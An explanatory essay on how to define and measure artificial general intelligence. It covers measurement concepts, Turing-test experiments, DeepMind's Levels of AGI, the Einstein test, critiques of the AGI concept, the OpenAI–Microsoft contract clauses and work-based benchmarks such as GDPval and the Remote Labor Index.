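# How to define artificial general intelligence by measured capability

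## What a definition of AGI is for and how tests are judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system with mental abilities about as broad as a person's and at least as strong. Unlike a chess program, which does one thing, such a system would do many, including things nobody prepared it for. Researchers agree on roughly this much, but not on which abilities count, how to test them or what score would qualify a system as AGI. When leaders of the chip maker Nvidia and the AI developer OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records.

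### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, asked what would happen to military stability once machines could build and run weapons without people. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take over from people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. This definition combines three things that a test would have to measure separately: the complexity and speed of the machinery, the ability to reason, and usefulness at work.

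Few people noticed the paper, and the term arose a second time. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in 2002 or so he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He was less happy with the words "general" and "intelligence", because he thought that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means. Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

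The term "artificial general intelligence" first served to rally researchers around a goal, which it could do without a precise definition. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that some researchers felt projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field, and they wanted to restore its original ambition. Others found the term insulting. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, thought it divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time.

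Since then, different people have come to use the term, and its meaning has changed. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published in the same magazine in September 2026, the science writer Musser describes how the idea of generality has merged with that of superhuman intelligence. He distinguishes generality, the range of things a system can do, from level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task put to them in words. Someone who cares only about generality can say that AGI arrived with those models, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google does. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness still does not apply the term to current systems, because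 he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn.

Common definitions of AGI also dropped physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could tell a joke and grease a car. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell says the definitions narrowed to what a person can do at an internet-connected computer.

In the autumn of 2026, Il Giornale's article *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è* ("Everyone is waiting for AGI, but nobody really knows what it is") compared prominent figures' differing descriptions of AGI. François Chollet, who designs AI benchmarks, describes a machine that learns new things as efficiently as people do. OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants human-like reliability.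 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, objects to the term itself, arguing that human intelligence is not general either.

### What hangs on a definition

A loose definition of AGI matters mainly when decisions depend on it, and several now do. Some governments mention AGI in their AI strategies and policies, and Mitchell points out that changing the definition could change how officials apply them. Contracts also mention AGI. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI made Microsoft the preferred commercial partner for every model up to AGI, but not for any after it.

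A decision can depend as heavily on a single number as on the definition of a word. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies agree on limits to development and tie them to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports two objections. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's head of AI replied that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Whatever the proposal's merits, these are the right kinds of objection because they concern what the number means and whether it means the same thing at every laboratory.

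Two people can accept every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Early in 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. Their standard, as quoted in Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), is "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", judged against familiar examples. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that the models score well on benchmarks, write fluently on many subjects and have solved some open problems in mathematics, but they deny that the models have general intelligence. They argue that the term has always meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that success on a fixed set of tasks cannot establish this.

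The two camps probably also disagree about how the models behave outside the tests. But even if they agreed about that and accepted the same test scores, one camp would call the models AGI and the other would not. More scores would not settle the dispute, because the camps disagree about what the scores would have to show for a model to count as AGI.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists and educational testers have worked on this sort of problem for about a century, and their terms apply well to AGI. A driving test illustrates most of them. The licensing authority wants to know whether a candidate can drive safely, but nobody can see that ability directly, and the examiner sees only half an hour of driving on one afternoon. The ability is the *construct*, the thing the test is meant to measure. General intelligence, reading ability and anxiety are also constructs.

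An *operational definition* states the procedure and the result that decide whether something qualifies. For the driving test, it might say that a candidate passes by driving for half an hour on public roads beside a trained examiner, with no dangerous faults and no more than a set number of minor ones. Two strangers could apply that rule and reach the same answer, but they might disagree about whether someone "drives safely". Legg's informal description of AGI, an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", is not yet operational because it leaves open Kahn's questions about which things and which people it means.

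A definition can also be tied too closely to its tests. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes this line along with his admission that the definition was narrow. Boring saw it as the only starting point for a rigorous discussion of the tests. If we accepted it as a complete definition, no intelligence test could be a bad one. An operational definition therefore needs a separate description of the ability, so that people can check whether the procedure measures it.

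*Capability* means what a system can do under stated conditions, regardless of what people use it for or how much it earns. For example, a driver who sells their car and takes the bus is still capable of driving.

*Reliability* is how far a score stays the same when someone repeats the test. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms, then 74, then 67 within a minute is unreliable. Repeating a test of an AI system can mean running the same model again, using new questions of the same kind, switching graders or changing the settings. A score may stay the same under one of these and change under another.

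*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score. A scale that always reads five kilograms too high is perfectly reliable but gives the wrong weight. A less obvious problem, which matters more for AI, arises when the scale is accurate but its owner takes the reading as a measure of fitness. The same instrument can therefore support one interpretation and fail to support another. The Turing test, in which a judge reads a typed conversation and tries to tell the machine from the person, had this problem. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live competition in 2014, although Kahn notes that it had hardly any of the abilities that people associate with human thought. The pass showed that the program could mislead judges for the length of a chat.

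*Measurement invariance* is the condition that equal scores reflect equal ability in different groups. Two people of different weights can both read 70 kilograms if one scale stands on tiles and the other on thick carpet, which upsets the mechanism. For AGI, the groups are people and machines. Mitchell observes that exams written for humans, such as the bar exam, fail to distinguish a program that repeats its training data from one that can think flexibly. Among people, a good mark usually goes with other skills that the exam doesn't test, because people who learn law tend to pick up those skills along the way. Nobody has shown that these skills also go together in machines.

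In AI research, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The written part of a driving test is similar, since every candidate gets the same kind of questions and every examiner uses the same answer key.

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which passes it the tasks and may supply tools and memory. The choice of harness can change a model's score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September claims, scored 62.7% on it with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Both figures are genuine, but each is incomplete unless the harness is reported with it.

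A *human baseline* is the set of scores that a described sample of people obtained on the same tasks under comparable conditions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person in the comparison group on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. How impressive that is depends on who those people were, how much practice they had and whether they had any reason to hurry.

### What “scientifically validated” can mean

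No authority controls who can use the phrase "scientifically validated", so a company could apply it to a test that its own staff wrote, ran and marked. The phrase deserves some trust when four conditions hold.

The first is a construct stated in writing before the results come in, so that nobody can adjust the target to fit the score. The procedure also has to be public in enough detail for a stranger to follow it, including the tasks or a fair sample of them, the harness, the number of attempts, the grading rule, and the people in the baseline. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a model that has seen the questions in training may simply recall the answers. Test designers can withhold the questions and still publish how they chose and scored them.

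A test also needs evidence, which others can reproduce, that its scores are repeatable and mean what they are claimed to mean. An inspector can check a shop's scale with a known weight, but there is no comparable standard for general intelligence, so evidence for what a score means has to be indirect. That evidence comes in several kinds, and no single experiment supplies them all.

Last, people with no stake in the result should examine the work. Astra's scores differ in how well they meet this standard. OpenAI itself reported most of them, while ARC Prize independently ran the evaluation on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize has no stake in the model but does have one in the benchmark, so its independence is limited. To its credit, it warns that a near-perfect score on the benchmark would not prove AGI.

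Validation also applies only to a particular test and use. Evidence that a test predicts safe driving in a family car doesn't show that it predicts safe driving in a lorry, and a benchmark that separates good coding models from poor ones may be a poor measure of general ability. If the harness, the questions or the intended conclusion changes, part of the validation has to be repeated.

In peer review, a few specialists read a manuscript and advise a journal or conference on whether its argument and methods are good enough to publish. They rarely rerun the experiments, so peer review is not a substitute for all this, though readers often treat it as one. A paper that proposes a new test can deserve publication for a new idea and careful reasoning, well before anyone has checked whether the scores repeat.

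In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed grading AI systems on a scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Scientific American pointed out that the proposal does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human level for comparison. The proposal's lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, called the choice of tasks an active area of research. Referees could approve such a paper in full and there would still be no test to validate. The name of a journal doesn't settle the question either, since Nature published both the essay by Chen and colleagues and a short reply from Quattrociocchi and colleagues.

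Researchers who want a definition that can withstand this kind of scrutiny have to make their decisions in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier. They first need to describe the ability precisely enough to rule things out, and to leave out economic output, since earnings depend on customers and prices as well as on skill. They then need to choose a measure, which might be a mathematical formula for reward or for speed of learning, or a battery of tests borrowed from human psychology. To interpret the results, they need human scores for comparison, a rule for combining scores and a pass mark. They can then check whether the scores repeat, whether they reflect the intended ability, and whether machines have a single general ability that one total could describe. They can judge a claim that a particular system is AGI only after these steps.

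## Stating what is to be measured

Legg describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can. His description doesn't specify which things or which people, whether the machine must already have the abilities or may learn them first, whether it may use a web browser, or whether it must be able to make a cup of coffee. Researchers who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have answered such questions differently without saying so.

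### Choices to make before writing a test

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions partly by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them. Existing ability is easier to test, since an examiner can set a task and mark the result, and it is what most users care about. But the list of possible tasks is endless, and developers can train a system on the ones they expect to be tested, so it can score well and still fail at tasks it wasn't trained on.

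Definitions based on learning avoid this problem. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's definition of AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Chollet goes further and measures only how efficiently a system learns. However, a learning test needs tasks that are new to the system, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. Such a test also gives no credit for skills the system already has. Morris and colleagues combine the two approaches by including the ability to learn new skills among the capabilities they require.

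A definition of AGI can cover only what a system does, or also how it does it. Gubrud's definition required machines to rival the brain in complexity, and the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a computer that really has a mind. Inner workings matter even to people who care only about results, because a system that works out an answer is more likely to cope with the next question than one that merely remembers it. But scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine, so nobody could apply a definition that required it. Morris and colleagues therefore define AGI by what it can do, though they allow that research into models' internal mechanisms may one day supply usable measures. In the meantime, testers can check whether a system is only remembering answers by giving it questions it hasn't seen.

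A definition of AGI should also state whether the range of tasks is limited. Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence covers every environment a computer could simulate, so it doesn't favour the things humans are good at. But nobody has turned that range into a practical test. Limiting the range to what people can do gives testers a list of tasks to draw on and people to compare with, though it leaves out abilities that no human has.

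People disagree about whether physical tasks belong on the list. Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" asks a machine to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, which takes perception and planning as well as a working arm. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, adds that much human thinking rests on bodily and emotional experience, and that many who study biological intelligence doubt the "cognitive" part can be separated from the rest. But a person who loses the use of their limbs doesn't lose their intelligence. Morris and colleagues say physical skill makes a system more general, but they don't require it. They also accept that a machine may need a body to learn some mental skills. If so, systems without bodies will do badly on those parts of a purely mental test, so the definition doesn't need to include a rule about bodies.

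Testers must also decide whether to test a model alone or with tools. A bare model's score measures what the model itself contributes. But people use calculators and search engines, and a model tested without them may be a poor guide to the system people will actually use. Morris and colleagues leave the choice open but suggest that it may depend on the task, and that a self-driving car, for instance, should probably be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, obtained with different harnesses, show how much the setup can matter. A sensible rule would be to specify the model together with its tools and memory, and to give the people in the comparison similar help.

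A related question is whether a developer can pool its systems. A company with a chess engine, a protein model and a chatbot could cover more ground with all three than with any one. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that the brain is a system of systems, and that some AI models already send each query to a specialised part of themselves, so having several components can't be disqualifying. A collection should be disqualified if a member of staff decides which program gets which task, because recognising the kind of problem is part of the ability being tested. If tasks go in at one place and the software does the rest, it seems fair to call the collection one system.

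### The imitation game

Alan Turing made several of these choices in 1950, in the first operational definition of machine intelligence. He set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed a game now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person. Only outward behaviour counts, and the machine needs no body because the messages are typed. Turing also meant the test to be broad, so the interrogator can ask about nearly anything.

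Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of this three-way version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Random guessing would pick the AI half the time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%.

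Both models had instructions to play a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and doesn't know much about the world. With only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator, their win rates fell to 36% and 38%.

A machine passes this game when judges fail to notice a difference, which could happen because they weren't paying attention. To check, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. It won 23% of the time, well below chance, so the judges could evidently spot a weak machine. Careless guessing also wouldn't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because it would produce a rate near 50%.

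In a smaller experiment in Finnish, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the machine also passed, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges gave 17 correct final verdicts and 16 incorrect ones, and were undecided in three, which met the criterion the researchers had registered beforehand. With so few games, though, the result is also compatible with judges being moderately able to spot the machine.

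The English-language study is better evidence that machines can pass, but it also shows why passing reveals little about general intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. A system that answered every question correctly would be identified as a machine, so the game rewards a capable machine for hiding part of its ability. Jones and Bergen call it a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. It does measure whether a program can stand in for a person in a short conversation without anyone noticing, which is important in practice.

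### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed the Turing test and eight other definitions and drew six principles from them. Two were among the choices above, namely to judge capabilities rather than processes, and to require mental tasks, including learning and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. They also want a definition to cover both generality and performance, since a model that attempts everything but often gets it wrong isn't yet AGI. A system should be judged by its potential, whether or not it is deployed, so a legal ban on using it wouldn't make it less intelligent. The test tasks should resemble real ones that people value, which researchers call ecological validity. Finally, they prefer a series of levels to a single threshold.

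These principles lead to a grid with breadth in the columns and performance in the rows. Morris and colleagues chose the examples in 2023, so "None yet" means none as of that year.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People completing tasks through an online marketplace |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
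| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; they call this superintelligence |

A general system reaches a level if it meets that standard on most mental tasks, and it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" matches many earlier ideas of AGI. The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing would be compared with that of fluent adults and, presumably, its chemistry with that of people who know chemistry. This makes "Competent AGI" a more demanding standard than its name suggests, since probably no single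 person reaches the middle of the skilled group on most mental tasks.

The grid's treatment of breadth is cruder, since it classes a system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades of generality instead. It is also unclear whether a tester should record how well a system performs with good prompts or how well it performs for most users. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert but say it may be only Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write good prompts.

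The larger gap, which Scientific American pointed out, is that the grid comes without a test. Morris and colleagues want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They expect that a system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks, but probably not all of them, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. A critic could then show fairly easily that a system falls short of a level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't, but showing that it has reached the level would require the whole benchmark. Without such a benchmark, a supporter and a critic could place the same model in different rows of the grid and both claim to be following the paper. Google DeepMind began to fill this gap with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists the parts of human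 cognition that an AGI should match.

### The Einstein test

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports a much more specific test suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI."

The proposal is attractive because it tests whether a system can come up with a new idea rather than prove someone else's, and if the cut-off holds, the system can't have memorised the answer. Examiners also know what a correct answer looks like, which they don't with a new theory. For example, when the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an approach to quantum gravity in November 2026 after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra, reactions ranged from praise to calling it a "publicity stunt", according to IO+'s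 *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

The test would be difficult to run. One later textbook in the training data could spoil it, and little text survives from before 1911 by current standards. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes an attempt by the researcher Michael Hla, who trained a fairly small model on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) written before 1900. The model failed to discover relativity or quantum physics, according to Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* ("No artificial Einstein"), but we can infer little about larger models from the failure of such a small one.

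The wording of the question matters too. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had very little data pointing to general relativity. The one known anomaly was a slight shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's starting assumptions. An examiner who hinted at those assumptions would therefore give away most of the problem.

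Even a clean pass would be evidence of only one ability. As with the bar exam, a machine could succeed without the other skills that a successful person would have. Mitchell recalls that scholars once thought a computer would need general human-level intelligence to beat people at chess, translate between languages or hold a conversation, and they were wrong each time. The general relativity test might be different, but someone would have to show that by testing the machine's other abilities.

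Failure would be even less informative, since almost every human would fail. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("The Einstein test in artificial intelligence") reports a similar objection from Elon Musk, who said that Einstein was an exception among people, so the test defines superintelligence rather than AGI. The test also fits badly with Hassabis's own definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have ("And I mean all," he says in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*). A single feat can't establish that a system has all of them, although it could be one item in a larger test.

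Adding a few more tasks helps only a little. Marcus once proposed five, among them understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues reply that passing all five might not show that a system is AGI, although failing some of them may show that it isn't.

A test of discovery measures only one kind of ability, but it can be repeated. The British research agency ARIA (2026) asks AI agents to work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. On one of its benchmarks, it gives each model 50 attempts so that researchers can see how much the results vary.

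### Whether to define AGI at all

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, would abandon the concept of AGI. They argue that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution made us good at what our survival required and left us poor at most other things. We don't notice this because we compare ourselves with one another. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only beside other humans, since an ordinary computer can beat him. They therefore consider it contradictory to define generality by human ability. They also consider it infeasible to require competence at every computable task, because a system with limited resources can't be good at all of them. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem.

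Hassabis and Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They are probably right, but a narrower definition is still possible. One could define AGI as the ability of a single system, with named tools, to do the range of mental tasks that people can do, including learning new ones. The theorem doesn't apply to this definition, which involves no claim about all possible problems. A researcher who still finds the word "general" too grand could rename the ability and use the same test.

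They propose replacing it with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. Their case for adaptation is persuasive, especially their point that nobody can test every skill one at a time. But they require other definitions to come with a clear metric, and theirs is not much clearer. They don't say whether speed means hours, examples or energy, and they leave "useful" undefined. Checking that a system can outdo people at *any* human task would also require the endless list of tasks they wanted to avoid.

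*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to AGI mainly as a goal, and proposes replacing it with several specific goals chosen by a wider range of people. It argues that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus, and that its vagueness makes poor science worse, because almost any result can seem to support a claim nobody has defined precisely. Both complaints are good reasons to define AGI more carefully, and a definition that states its tasks and conditions largely avoids them. A researcher could also use such a definition to measure systems without believing that anyone ought to build AGI.

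Their other objections still apply under a narrower definition. One is that once a benchmark attracts publicity, developers have reason to pursue a high score whether or not it reflects anything useful. An official AGI test would attract more publicity than most benchmarks. Keeping questions secret and writing new ones can limit the damage but won't remove the incentive.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that definitions of intelligence contain judgements about which abilities are worth having, even when presented as purely technical. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) places *Levels of AGI* among the accounts that start from a seemingly neutral aim, in this case a common language for comparing models. Yet Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value, so somebody has to decide which people and which tasks. A careful definition can't avoid that decision, but it can record who made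 it and why, so that others can substitute their own tasks and see whether the result changes.

Mitchell doubts that anyone yet knows enough to define AGI. She writes that most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a complex mix of general and specialised abilities, not a quantity on a single scale. A definition that reports a separate score for each ability is consistent with this view. Her doubt about separating mental abilities from bodies and social life is harder to answer. A test of mental tasks can measure how a system performs on those tasks, but if she is right, it may leave out much of what makes people intelligent, and its users would have to claim less for it. She thinks the meaning of AGI will become clear only through long scientific work on the general principles of intelligence, which is a good reason not to treat any current definition as final. But that work will also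 need measurements, and a provisional definition gives researchers something specific to test and correct.

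## Separating capability from economic output

People who define AGI by the work a system can do or the money it brings in often confuse four quantities: success on a test task, success on paid work, the effect on a firm's output, and revenue. Such definitions are appealing because people do many of their mental tasks for pay.

Translation software shows how capability differs from economic output. An examiner can test the software by having it translate a set of sentences and marking the result. Paid work demands more, since a client with a 300-page manual wants each part to have the same name throughout and the diagrams to stay intact. A publisher that buys the software may publish more books each year, but only if its editors and printers can keep up. The software maker's revenue depends on its prices, sales staff and competitors. If a rival gave away an equally good program, that revenue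 could quickly collapse, although the maker's software would translate as well as before.

Test tasks and samples of paid work can measure capability fairly directly, as long as testers state the conditions. Output and revenue also depend on everything else a business needs to succeed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to do work, but the company's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it by profit for a time.

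### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition before it had any customers, because the definition concerns doing work rather than earning money from it. The words "highly autonomous" also exclude a tool that needs a person to direct every step.

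The definition isn't operational, though. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and a system might pass on one count and fail on another. "Outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper. Plumbing is economically valuable, so the charter seems to require physical skill, yet Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's public definition as covering only cognitive tasks. The value of work also changes with technology. People once earned a living by doing arithmetic, until electronic calculators took over. Arithmetic still takes the same ability, but it would no longer add much to a list of economically valuable work.

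These ambiguities mattered because OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft used nearly the same words. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so OpenAI might gain from declaring AGI. Fortune reports that OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived.

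A later agreement reportedly tied the decision to profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The condition was the ability to generate these profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn them first. But that ability still depends on what customers will pay and what competitors charge.

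The threshold came from the limit on investors' returns. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion. If the investors had negotiated a limit half as high, the contract would have counted a system as AGI at half the profit, with no difference in what the system could do.

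The companies changed the procedure again in October 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less now depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. However, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but the announcement didn't give the experts a criterion for AGI. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

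Two months later the companies replaced the AGI condition with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence, no longer exclusive, would run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. techyes (2026) reports that neither the panel nor any AGI trigger remains. The companies said they wanted more predictability, which dates provide because they are easy to verify.

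OpenAI's leaders have since used the term more freely. In September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. When one of them asked whether this was an official declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?", 2026).

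### The employment test

The idea of testing machines on jobs is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" as an alternative to the Turing test. Machines would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the share of those jobs they could do acceptably. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as more demanding than Goertzel's, in which a robot must enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson evidently did not limit his test to office work, since the sample occupations in his lecture slides included housekeeping cleaner as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

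The employment test has advantages over the imitation game. A receptionist has to deal with whoever walks in, and a machine gains nothing by pretending to know less than it does. The test can also measure partial progress.

Nilsson claimed that machines with human-level intelligence could do most of the tasks people are paid for. But it doesn't follow that machines doing most of those tasks would have human-level intelligence, because a thousand special-purpose machines might do a thousand jobs between them.

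Running the full test would also be slow and expensive, since some jobs take months to judge. Two benchmarks from October 2025 use samples of work instead.

### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how well models do real professional tasks. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

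People from those occupations, averaging 14 years of experience, then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished product. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabeled work from a model and from the professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

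This doesn't mean that the model could do nearly half of these people's jobs. The tasks come with all the context a worker needs, but finding out what a client or manager wants is often a large part of real work. Performance fell when the researchers supplied less context. They also excluded tasks that required communication between people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten know-how.

Comparing a model's work with a professional's also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was, so a slightly untidy report and a financial forecast with a disastrous error can both count as losses. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess who or what had produced the work, because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

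### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere, then filtered and cleaned the collection until 240 remained. These include video games, architectural drawings, product designs and audio production. The projects took the people who made them 28.9 hours on average, but a few very long projects raised that figure, and the median was 11.5 hours.

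Each project comes with the original brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Three evaluators judge whether the AI's version meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass. At launch, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, scored 2.5%.

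In the same month, two careful attempts to sample economically valuable work gave best results of 47.6% and 2.5%. The Remote Labor Index, which gave the lower figure, has longer projects and far more visual and audio work. Its evaluators also ask whether a client would accept the result, which is probably a harder standard for nearly good work to meet. Neither collection is a random sample of paid work. Anyone applying OpenAI's charter definition would first have to choose between such samples, and that choice could determine whether a system counts as AGI.

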